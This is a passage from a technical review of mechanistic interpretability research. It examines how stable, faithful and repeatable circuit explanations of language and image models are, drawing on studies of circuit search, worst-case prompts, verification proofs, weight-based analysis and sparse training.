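Gemma-2-2B used different circuits for adding an eight-digit number to a two-digit one and for the reverse, even though the order does not change the sum. It was also generally more accurate when the first number was longer, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Accuracy fell smoothly within clusters as the numbers got longer, but steeply between some neighbouring subtasks in different clusters, such as six digits plus six and six digits plus seven. These are correlations, and Sun did not test whether changing the circuits would change accuracy.

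This instability comes from the model, so a better search would not remove it. The circuits group by the relative length of the numbers, a pattern we would not expect from search noise alone. A researcher who averaged over all 64 subtasks would get a single addition circuit and miss that the model does not use a single method.

In the second study, phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, evaluated Boolean expressions. Parentheses make no difference in an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, so a model that had learned this rule would use the same circuit with and without them. Phi-1.5 used significantly different circuits for the two forms. When Sun added parentheses, its accuracy fell by 40% and its answers tended to flip.

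Parentheses can matter once an expression also contains "and". For example, "not False and False" is false, but "not (False and False)" is true. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits with and without parentheses, but its accuracy stayed steady and its answers were more consistent. The same was true when Sun added "or". Changing circuits was appropriate in these cases, so a circuit should stay the same only where the task calls for a single method.

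The circuits differed significantly in all three comparisons, but accuracy fell in only one. Someone who did not already know when parentheses matter could not have predicted which one from the stability scores.

In a third study, Sun found that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in steps, raised both accuracy and circuit stability on questions about sports. But Sun divided the questions at random, and notes that this measures variation between samples more than differences between real subtasks.

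### Ordinary prompts on which the circuit fails

Some failures occur without any rewording. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. For each circuit, they formed a million pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. They ran the circuit on the clean prompt, with activations outside the circuit taken from the corrupted prompt, and measured the KL divergence between its output and the full model's.

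Clean and corrupted prompts were paired in two ways. In matched pairs, the two prompts differ only in the ways they did in the original tests of the circuits, so both prompts in an indirect object identification (IOI) pair mention the same place and object. In mixed pairs, any corrupted prompt can go with any clean one.

| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: maximum | Mixed: mean | Mixed: maximum |
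|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the mixed pairs on the grounds that the accepted explanation of IOI makes no use of the place or object, so changing them should do no harm. The objection is that mixed pairs also combine activations that never occur together in normal text, which can do damage of its own. The matched results are therefore stronger evidence, and they are bad enough. If the model is nearly certain of a name, a divergence of 7 means that the circuit gives that name a probability of about one in a thousand.

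In all ten of the worst-matched IOI cases listed, the model gave the right name and the circuit gave the repeated name, which is the mistake the mechanism is supposed to prevent. In one case, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The model's top answer was "Stephen", while the circuit put "Jacob" far ahead of every other answer.

The object in seven of these ten prompts is a kiss or a necklace, although these are only two of the eight objects in the dataset. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects may activate parts of the model that are otherwise dormant. They have not found the parts responsible, and some other objects also gave bad results. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst mixed pairs involved the same corrupted prompt, whose parameters included "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the word did not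 appear in the clean prompt.

The Greater-than circuit held up much better. Even in its ten worst mixed cases, the circuit and the model agreed on the most likely year. Their outputs diverged because the two prompts call for very different probabilities. After 1694, only a few endings are valid, while the corrupted prompt, which ends in 01, allows almost any. This circuit fails all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests but is the most reliable of the three circuits in the worst case, so the two kinds of test measure different things.

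Evidence for a circuit is also stronger if the circuit can be used to predict which difficult inputs the full model will get wrong. Since the IOI circuit relies on the repeated name, Wang and colleagues reasoned that GPT-2 small should struggle if the correct name was repeated too, and they built prompts that misled the model this way. In control prompts that instead mentioned the wrong name a third time, the model preferred that name only 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on normal prompts. They concede that someone could have found the misleading prompts without knowing the circuit.

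Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many prompts a worst-case test needs to bound a given percentile of the divergence. If a researcher samples 1,049 independent pairs, the 99.5th percentile of the sampled divergences has a 95% probability of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000 pairs. Such a bound covers nearly all inputs of the kind sampled, but the divergence on the rest could still be arbitrarily large.

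### Extreme scores from small effects

Not every terrible score on a single prompt means that the circuit has failed. In 2024, Miller and colleagues reported that a circuit with a good average can have wildly varying scores on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that much of this variation comes from the way researchers calculate the score. For one prompt, unfaithfulness is

|1 − circuit's effect / model's effect|

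where the effect is how far the output measure moves between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Take two prompts, with invented numbers, on which the circuit misses the model's effect by the same amount, 0.10:

Large effect: |1 − 0.30 / 0.40| = 0.25

Small effect: |1 − 0.105 / 0.005| = 20

The second score is 80 times the first because changing the prompt barely changes the model's output. In the agreement data, a score of about 20 occurred in a template where most prompts scored well. Each prompt had its own circuit, so averaging over different prompts during the search could not have caused that score. Prompts with small model effects tended to have high unfaithfulness, while the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where the effect was larger.

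Scores for single prompts also vary erratically with circuit size. On the same prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 edges and about 80 for a larger one. A small circuit can match the model on one prompt by luck and stop matching it when more edges are added.

Division is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that when the model's effect is small, importance is spread more evenly over the edges, so a circuit of fixed size captures a smaller share of the effect, even if the amount it misses is small. They call this selective contribution scaling.

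To fix this, they add up the effects over all prompts before dividing. This stops small effects from dominating, but it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In the example above, the circuit's effects and the model's both add up to 0.405, so the combined unfaithfulness is 0, even though the circuit was wrong on both prompts. Also reporting the average size of the raw gap would reveal these errors. *Query Circuits* introduces another score, normalised deviation faithfulness, meant to be more robust for single prompts.

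None of this accounts for the IOI circuit's failures on worst-case inputs. KL divergence is not divided by the model's effect, and in the worst matched cases the circuit assigns high probability to a different name.

### Proving agreement over a whole region

Sampling can't rule out a bad input that nobody has tried. Hadad and colleagues rule it out for small image classifiers with software that proves properties of neural networks. The user specifies a region of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and the software tries to prove that no input in the region produces such an output. Here the region contains every image whose pixels differ from those of a given image by at most a small amount.

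Such software normally examines one network, but checking faithfulness means comparing two, the model and the circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore combine the full network and a copy of it into one network, with both receiving the same input. In the copy, everything outside the circuit is held at fixed values. They then use the software to try to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a tolerance δ everywhere in the region.

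A second construction deals with the choice of replacement values. The circuit now receives one fixed image, and the full network receives any image in the region. The values the full network computes for the parts outside the circuit are used as replacements in the circuit's copy. A proof shows that the circuit's output stays close to the model's output on the fixed image for every set of replacement values the region can produce. At least within the region, this answers the complaint that using zeros or averages as replacements is arbitrary.

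The experiments used four standard datasets. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the parts were neurons. For the other three, they were convolutional filters, which detect a local pattern across an image. Hadad and colleagues removed parts one by one, checking faithfulness either on sampled inputs or by proof, and then tested how many of the resulting circuits were faithful over the whole input region.

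| Dataset | Sampled circuits that held | Average parts, sampled | Average parts, proved | Average time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held, by construction, and had at most a few more parts than the sampled ones. The sampled circuits took less than a second to find, but most failed on some input very close to the images used to check them. Similarly, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages as replacement values, depending on the dataset, held over the whole range of replacements. The proved circuits in this test were about the same size as those, and slightly smaller for MNIST, but took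 up to 90 minutes to find.

Together, the two guarantees also make the test of faithfulness monotonic under two conditions, so that adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The conditions are that the range of replacements includes the input region, and that any mixture of allowed values from different inputs is also allowed. Before a part joins the circuit, the proof already covers every allowed value it could take. Once the part joins, it computes its own value, which is one of those allowed values, so the proof also covers the larger circuit.

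Monotonicity makes faithful circuits dual to the blocking sets used earlier to set a lower bound on circuit size. The smallest set of parts that includes at least one from every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit, and the smallest set that includes at least one part from every faithful circuit is a smallest blocking set. In the earlier example, the blocking sets were P alone and Q with R, so the smallest faithful circuits are P with Q and P with R. Both contain P, so P alone is the smallest blocking set. The duality links the two basic experiments, because keeping only a faithful circuit preserves the behaviour and removing a whole blocking set breaks it.

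The networks in these experiments come from an annual competition for verification software and are tiny compared with language models. For larger networks, the software usually saves time by calculating approximate bounds on the output, so it may fail to prove a true claim.

Faster software would not solve a further problem with language. A small change in pixel values gives another image of the same thing, but most small changes to the numbers that represent a word don't correspond to any word. Rewording a prompt replaces whole tokens and moves others, which takes it far outside any small region around the original. A proof covering such a region around every prompt in an IOI dataset would therefore not show that the circuit works when the names change places.

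## Connections that can be read from the weights without any input

Sampled prompts and proofs over small regions both tie a circuit to particular inputs. A trained network's weights are the same for every input, so a connection visible in the weights exists even on prompts nobody has tried. This is the strictest sense of input independence, because a researcher could find the connection without running the model.

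Olah and colleagues read the connections of curve detectors in an image classifier directly from its weights. This is harder in transformers because the tokens that an attention head attends to vary with the prompt, and the neurons in MLP blocks often respond to many unrelated things.

### Fixed matrices, changing attention

An attention head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O). Let x_t be the residual stream at position t. Apart from a constant scaling factor, the head's score for attending from position t to an earlier position s is

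score(t, s) = x_tᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_s

A softmax function turns the scores into attention weights A(t, s), which add up to 1 for each t. The head then adds this to the stream at position t:

output(t) = sum over s of A(t, s) × (W_O W_V) x_s

An attention head's query-key matrix, W_Qᵀ W_K, and output-value matrix, W_O W_V, are fixed once training ends. The first determines which pairs of signals attract attention, and the second determines what the head writes when it attends to something. Only the attention pattern A changes with the prompt. We can therefore read from the weights that a head tends to copy a token, but not how much it copies on a given prompt. For example, if full attention on "Mary" would raise the logit of "Mary" by 2, the head adds 1.8 with 90% of its attention on that name and 0.2 with 10%.

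In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP blocks, researchers can translate a head's query-key and output-value matrices into tables of tokens. Multiplying the output-value matrix by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table of how attending to each token affects the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, this table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers mostly look at the largest, many of which show copying.

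Such tables can also reveal a model's mistakes before a researcher runs any prompts. One table links "keep" to the current word, "in" or "at", and the other links "keep" to the next word, "mind" or "bay", but neither covers all three words. A head that makes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind" more likely.

In deeper models, a head's input also includes the outputs of earlier heads and MLP blocks, so tables of tokens cover only the most direct path. Tracing the other paths requires a method for analyzing how the MLP blocks transform their inputs.

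### Transcoders

The effect of a signal passing through an MLP block depends on everything else the block receives, because its neurons are nonlinear. A patching score or gradient measured through the block is therefore specific to the prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this by replacing the block with a transcoder, a much wider MLP trained to approximate the block's output with few units active at a time. Each unit, or feature, has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation.

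A later feature reads the stream by taking a dot product with its own encoder vector. Feature i therefore contributes the following to a later feature j at the same position:

contribution = activation of i × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

Unlike the activation, the dot product doesn't change with the input. If the dot product is 0.8, feature i contributes 2.4 when its activation is 3 and nothing when its activation is 0. The 0.8 is called a virtual weight because it acts like a weight between two features, though the model doesn't store it as a single number. If the connection runs through an attention head, the head's output-value matrix goes between the two vectors, and the attention weight multiplies the result.

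Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the benefit of reading connections from the weights with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching one prompt might show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames could do the same or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. The virtual weights show every feature that could contribute directly to the later one. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix shows which tokens activate it directly. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "kowski", "chenko" and "owsky", which suggests the feature responds to surnames without anyone having to look at example texts.

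They also tested whether they could work out what a feature does without seeing the text that activates it. For one feature, they traced contributions from earlier features whose top tokens were semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the hidden examples confirmed this. The test still depended partly on inputs, because they used activations from the hidden prompts to decide which connections to follow.

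Evidence from weights and from patching can also support each other. Earlier patching work on the greater-than task had found that the MLP block in layer 10 matters and that one attention head in layer 9 feeds it. Dunefsky and colleagues ran 100 prompts to choose the block's most relevant features, then read those features' connections through that head from the weights. The strongest connections led back to early-layer features for two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

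The method has two main limitations. A transcoder only approximates the original block, so a connection between its features may not match the model's own computation. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it can show that a head moved a name to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to that name, which is often the main question in a task like IOI.

### Large weights between features that never meet

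A model can have far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. Their vectors then cannot all be perpendicular, so many unrelated features have nonzero dot products, some of them large. If two features are never active together, a virtual weight of 0.8 between them has no effect when the model processes ordinary text. Such connections are a kind of interference weight, a by-product of representing many features in fewer dimensions.

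A simple correction multiplies each virtual weight by how active the source feature is, on average, when the target is active. Dunefsky and colleagues introduced this score. Anthropic adopted it in its 2025 work on tracing circuits and added a version that gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

corrected weight = virtual weight × average(source × target) / average(target)

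Suppose the target has an activation of 2 on two tokens out of ten and 0 on the rest, and the source has an activation of 3 on one of those two tokens and 0 everywhere else. The average product of their activations is 0.6 and the target's average activation is 0.4. The ratio is 1.5, so a virtual weight of 0.3 becomes 0.45. A virtual weight of 0.8 between features that are never active together becomes 0.

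The correction makes the result depend on a dataset again. It can also hide real connections. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so a strong inhibitory connection is scored as interference. And because the activation statistics can outweigh the virtual weight, a very small weight may get a high score.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference directly in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, then wrote out its roughly 331 million virtual weights. In one example, the model must complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. The connection is real, but it makes the prediction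 worse whenever it affects the output.

They estimated how much removing each weight changes the output, which they call the weight's effectiveness. For a sample of weights, they also measured how much removal raises the loss. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "utions" far down the list and the correct "E" up to second place. Large weights were not always misleading, though, since the largest ones from a feature for Chinese text pointed to pieces of Chinese characters, which makes sense.

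Looking at only one route can also mislead. The largest positive weights into a feature that detects line breaks in code came from the token's position in the text. But another route, through attention, carried almost exactly the opposite signal, so the two added up to a nearly constant value. Someone who read only the direct weights would have wrongly concluded that the feature depends on position.

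Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But this left about 100 million weights, and nearly half of a random sample of all the weights had a positive average effect on the model's predictions. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, would preserve 90% of the total benefit, which is still almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a sparse description would need different features, rather than a better way to filter the connections between the existing ones.

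A virtual weight is therefore better evidence of what a model could do than of what it does. Patching has the opposite weakness, since its results depend on the prompts used. For instance, the hypothetical incidental path looked important only with a certain corrupted prompt. Its weights are the same for every prompt, and reading them would show that the path boosts new names in general rather than the right answer, but not how often the model relies on it.

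### Splitting the weights themselves

Transcoders add a second network whose features may not match the original's parts. Parameter decomposition instead splits the model's own weights into components. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training encodes mechanisms in the weights, it makes sense to look for them there. Tests on activations can also fail to distinguish between circuits. In *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, versions of a toy circuit with different edges tie on every score.

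Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and learn a set of component vectors. Training pursues three aims:

- **Faithfulness**: the components add up to the original weights. This is stricter than matching the model's behaviour, since different weights can produce the same behaviour.
- **Minimality**: on any input, the few components with the most influence reproduce the output when the rest are left out.
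- **Simplicity**: each component involves as few layers and independent directions as possible.

They tested the method on toy networks with known mechanisms. One network represents five features in two dimensions, so the method should find five components, one per feature. Standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition can find at most two. The learned components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too small. Another network computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. The method found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of a second function.

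The method took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that takes less compute, is more robust, and avoids the shrinkage. It splits each matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another, and it learns to predict which pieces matter on a given input.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except its embeddings. Their method gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at every token, and requires the output to stay the same when any combination of unimportant pieces is removed. During training, it searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

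The search matters because pieces can cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would discard them. The stricter test keeps both because removing either one alone shifts the logit by 2.

The decomposition has about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 active at each token. The table shows the model's prediction loss when different pieces are kept:

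| Pieces kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All pieces | 2.72 |
| Unimportant pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, although that figure looks close to the original loss. The worst-case results are weaker. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is clearly not robust to the longer search, though they doubt that complete robustness would be desirable.

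*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) splits a weight matrix into fixed pieces but uses data to find them, because a matrix has many possible decompositions and the weights alone do not show which one matches what the model does. The method ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of one matrix, which makes it practical for larger models. To measure the connection between two pieces, it multiplies how well the first piece's output direction matches the second's input direction by how active the two are together, similar to the correction for virtual weights.

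Cao and colleagues applied their method to one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. To test the pieces it found in Gemma-2-2B, they gave a language model five text examples and had it pick the one that belonged to a different piece. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 20%, the chance rate, for pieces found by the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. In GPT-2 small, the pieces reproduced known parts of the IOI circuit, and connections between them, although the method was not trained on circuit labels. However, Cao and colleagues did not require the pieces to add up to the original matrix, as earlier work had, so their claim to have split the weights themselves is weaker.

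Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation required by separating only the pieces that process chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component. They extracted the part of a four-block model that handles CSS, the code that styles web pages, using about 7% of the computation needed for the model's full decomposition. In a 12-block model, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs. But the method loses input independence, because the researcher again has to choose the inputs first.

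### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network with so few connections that people can follow them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code, setting all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The smallest circuits they found for 20 simple tasks had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models with a similar overall loss.

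One circuit, with nine edges, determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. An early MLP block produces two signals, one that marks any opening quotation mark and one that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues found their circuits by pruning the model on examples of each task. They then asked whether someone could have traced three of these circuits from the weights alone. Tracing a circuit this way is harder if its parts have many other connections.

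| Task | Connections between the circuit's parts and the rest of the model | Tracing without task data |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | Looks possible |
| Track whether a variable is a set or a string | 100 | May be difficult |
| Count how deeply lists are nested | 283, plus 1,217 from parts left out of the simplified account | Probably difficult |

Even in a model built for the purpose, only the simplest of the three circuits looks readable without data. Single weights may be easier to explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. But a weight can contribute differently to several circuits, so explaining it does not show which circuit uses it on a given prompt.

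Sparsity doesn't replace the other criteria. Wu and colleagues found that it did not make the circuits for different templates more alike, and Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which small, readable circuits were sometimes unfaithful to the model. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best models. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues instead trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

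The nesting circuit is the best evidence that understanding the connections can add something to patching. It measures depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The full model made this mistake on long lists, and the error closely followed the strength of the depth signal. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they also use an average, but nobody traced the circuit in those models.

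## Whether repeating the search returns the same circuit

Researchers can read very few circuits from the weights alone, so they usually search for them with a sample of prompts. A second search of the same network with other prompts or slightly different settings may return a different circuit. Since the network has not changed, the difference must come from the search.

Repeatability matters whenever someone compares circuits. Suppose the circuits found before and after further training have a Jaccard index of 0.6. If two searches of the same network, with no training in between, also return circuits with an index of 0.6, the comparison is not evidence that training changed the mechanism.

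### A circuit as an estimate

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* puts the problem in statistical terms. Patching gives an edge a score for one pair of clean and corrupted prompts, but the researcher wants the average score over every prompt that belongs to the task. Nobody can try them all, so the researcher averages over a sample. A selection rule, such as "keep the 200 highest-scoring edges", then turns the averages into a circuit. The circuit depends on the sample, the scoring method and the rule as well as on the network.

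Small errors in edge scores can change which edges the search selects. Suppose there is room for one more edge in the circuit, and edges A and B have true average scores of 0.50 and 0.48. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts, a sample of 100 prompts gives each average a standard error of 0.025. Assuming the two errors are independent, B scores higher than A in about 29% of samples. With a standard deviation of 0.5, this happens in about 39%.

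Those invented spreads are realistic. The researchers patched the edges of GPT-2 small one by one, without approximation, on the greater-than and IOI tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. With EAP, which estimates the same effect from a single gradient, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. So part of the variation is real, because an edge matters more on some prompts than on others, and EAP adds further noise. Exact patching took too much compute to repeat on larger models.

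### Searching again with other prompts

To see how this affects whole circuits, the researchers used the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating sampling error. They built 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement, ran EAP-IG on each, and averaged the Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits. They also repeated the search on newly generated datasets and, for every task except subject-verb agreement, on paraphrased prompts.

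| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
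| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

The bootstrap average is 0.56, or 0.50 without the perfect score in the last row, which comes from a circuit with a single edge. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it reaches 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. In the bootstrap column, only the one-edge circuit reaches 0.8.

The table's columns compare circuits of very different quality, so they are weak evidence that paraphrasing matters less than resampling. On IOI, the bootstrap circuits for Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. An average over mixed wordings can also hide the differences between templates that Wu and colleagues found.

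The index is also sensitive to small differences when circuits are very small. A search of Llama-3.2-1B with the standard settings returned seven edges for IOI, and two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an index of only 0.75. So the low scores partly reflect searches that had not found a good circuit. A researcher who ran the search once could not have told this from the edges alone.

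### Changing the settings

The prompts are only one source of variation. For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the researchers varied the resampling, the scoring method, the replacement value, the way of averaging and the pruning, and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the graph's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. About half of those edges appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 in at least 30%. The paper's count has seven edges in more than 80% of the circuits, but its list of frequencies has only four above 80% and two just below.

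These numbers are less discouraging than the overlaps. The search kept selecting edges from the same 1.4% of the graph, and it selected a handful of them especially often. The most frequent edge appears in 91.5% of circuits and runs from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output. Earlier patching work had already singled out that block. A small core of edges seems to be robust, while the rest seem to depend on the settings.

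In other cases the circuits had hardly any common core. The researchers ran seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the most central of the seven. For the greater-than task, the central circuit had 28 edges. Another configuration returned a circuit of ten edges, only three of which were also in the central circuit, giving an index of 0.086. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so a researcher could not have used this measure of faithfulness to choose between them.

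When the researchers corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the circuits found in GPT-2 small also changed with the amount of noise, and their overlap was most erratic at an amplitude of about 0.2. With more noise, the search identifies which parts of the network carry the effect of a large change rather than a small one.

The tests that researchers use to judge a circuit vary as much as the searches. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices behind every ablation experiment:

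- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths;
- which replacement value to use;
- whether to replace it at every token position or only at some;
- whether to destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one;
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else.

The output measure is a further choice. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

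Wang and colleagues, for example, described the IOI circuit in terms of edges between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. This let the remaining heads exchange signals along any edge between them, including edges outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues retested it edge by edge, along with two other published circuits, and found that faithfulness was highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in method. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit, and that the best circuit for a task depends partly on the kind of ablation.

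### Seven choices varied together

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, crossed seven choices in one experiment. His motivation is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach their decisions. A circuit would be poor documentation if a second competent analyst, using the same tool, would report an incompatible one.

The experiment used IOI in GPT-2 small, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the experiment. The seven choices were the search objective, the replacement value, the kind of corrupted prompt, the evaluation measure, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. All runs with one of the search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. No circuit met the threshold in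 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 produced a result.

The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04, and only 1% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Some of this low overlap comes from differences in size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and the Jaccard index between a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge one cannot exceed 0.001. About 18% of all pairs combine these two sizes. The median therefore reflects differences in how many edges were kept as well as in which edges were ranked as important.

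Mahale was more interested in what an analyst would write down. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement with two parts: whether the circuit lies mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random lead to different statements. If n_c specifications lead to statement c, and N is the total, then

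flip rate = 1 − sum over c of n_c(n_c − 1) / N(N − 1)

The probability that two randomly drawn specifications lead to different statements was 73.2%, where the maximum for nine possible statements is 88.9%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of specifications, was that the circuit is distributed and lies in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it is sparse and lies in late layers. Mahale proposes that a regulator accept a claim only if a large majority of defensible specifications lead to it. Even the most lenient version of his proposal requires 80%.

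Agreeing on any one choice in advance would not have helped much:

| What all analysts agree on | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Size threshold | 70.7% |
| Replacement value | 70.1% |
| Evaluation measure | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The small effect of the seed is consistent with the bootstrap results, which concern single edges. A statement about layers can remain true even if many edges change. Fixing the seed is also unlikely to have a noticeable effect while six other choices still vary.

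The last row is the most important because it compares only circuits of the same size. Analysts with such circuits would still disagree more than a quarter of the time about where in the network the behaviour is. That average includes circuits above 2,000 edges, which all led to the same statement. If those circuits were excluded and the statement again included the size class, the flip rate at equal size would be about 45%.

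Mahale compared these results with random circuits of the same size. The discovered circuits were more stable on average, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3% for the random ones, so the searches do better than random selection. The order reverses between 500 and 2,000 edges, but only because a random draw of 1,000 edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small and so always leads to the same statement.

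One reply to all this is that the circuits might look different and still do the same thing. Mahale tested this by recording, for every prompt, whether each circuit got the answer right, and then comparing these verdicts between circuits. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts. But two circuits that are each right most of the time will often agree by accident, so he also calculated Cohen's kappa:

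kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two unrelated circuits are each right on 70% of prompts, by chance they will both be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%, so they will agree on 58%. An observed agreement of 60% would give a kappa of about 0.05. Mahale's average kappa was 0.015, and he concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated and so cannot be interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

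That conclusion goes further than the verdicts allow. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on circuit size, and 51% is about what guessing between the two names would achieve. If two circuits can barely do the task, their verdicts are mostly noise and kappa will be near zero whatever the circuits have in common. A right-or-wrong verdict also discards how strongly a circuit favours a name. The low kappa does show that many circuits which passed a published threshold were not good copies of the model. (What it would take for two different circuits to count as the same mechanism is a separate question.)

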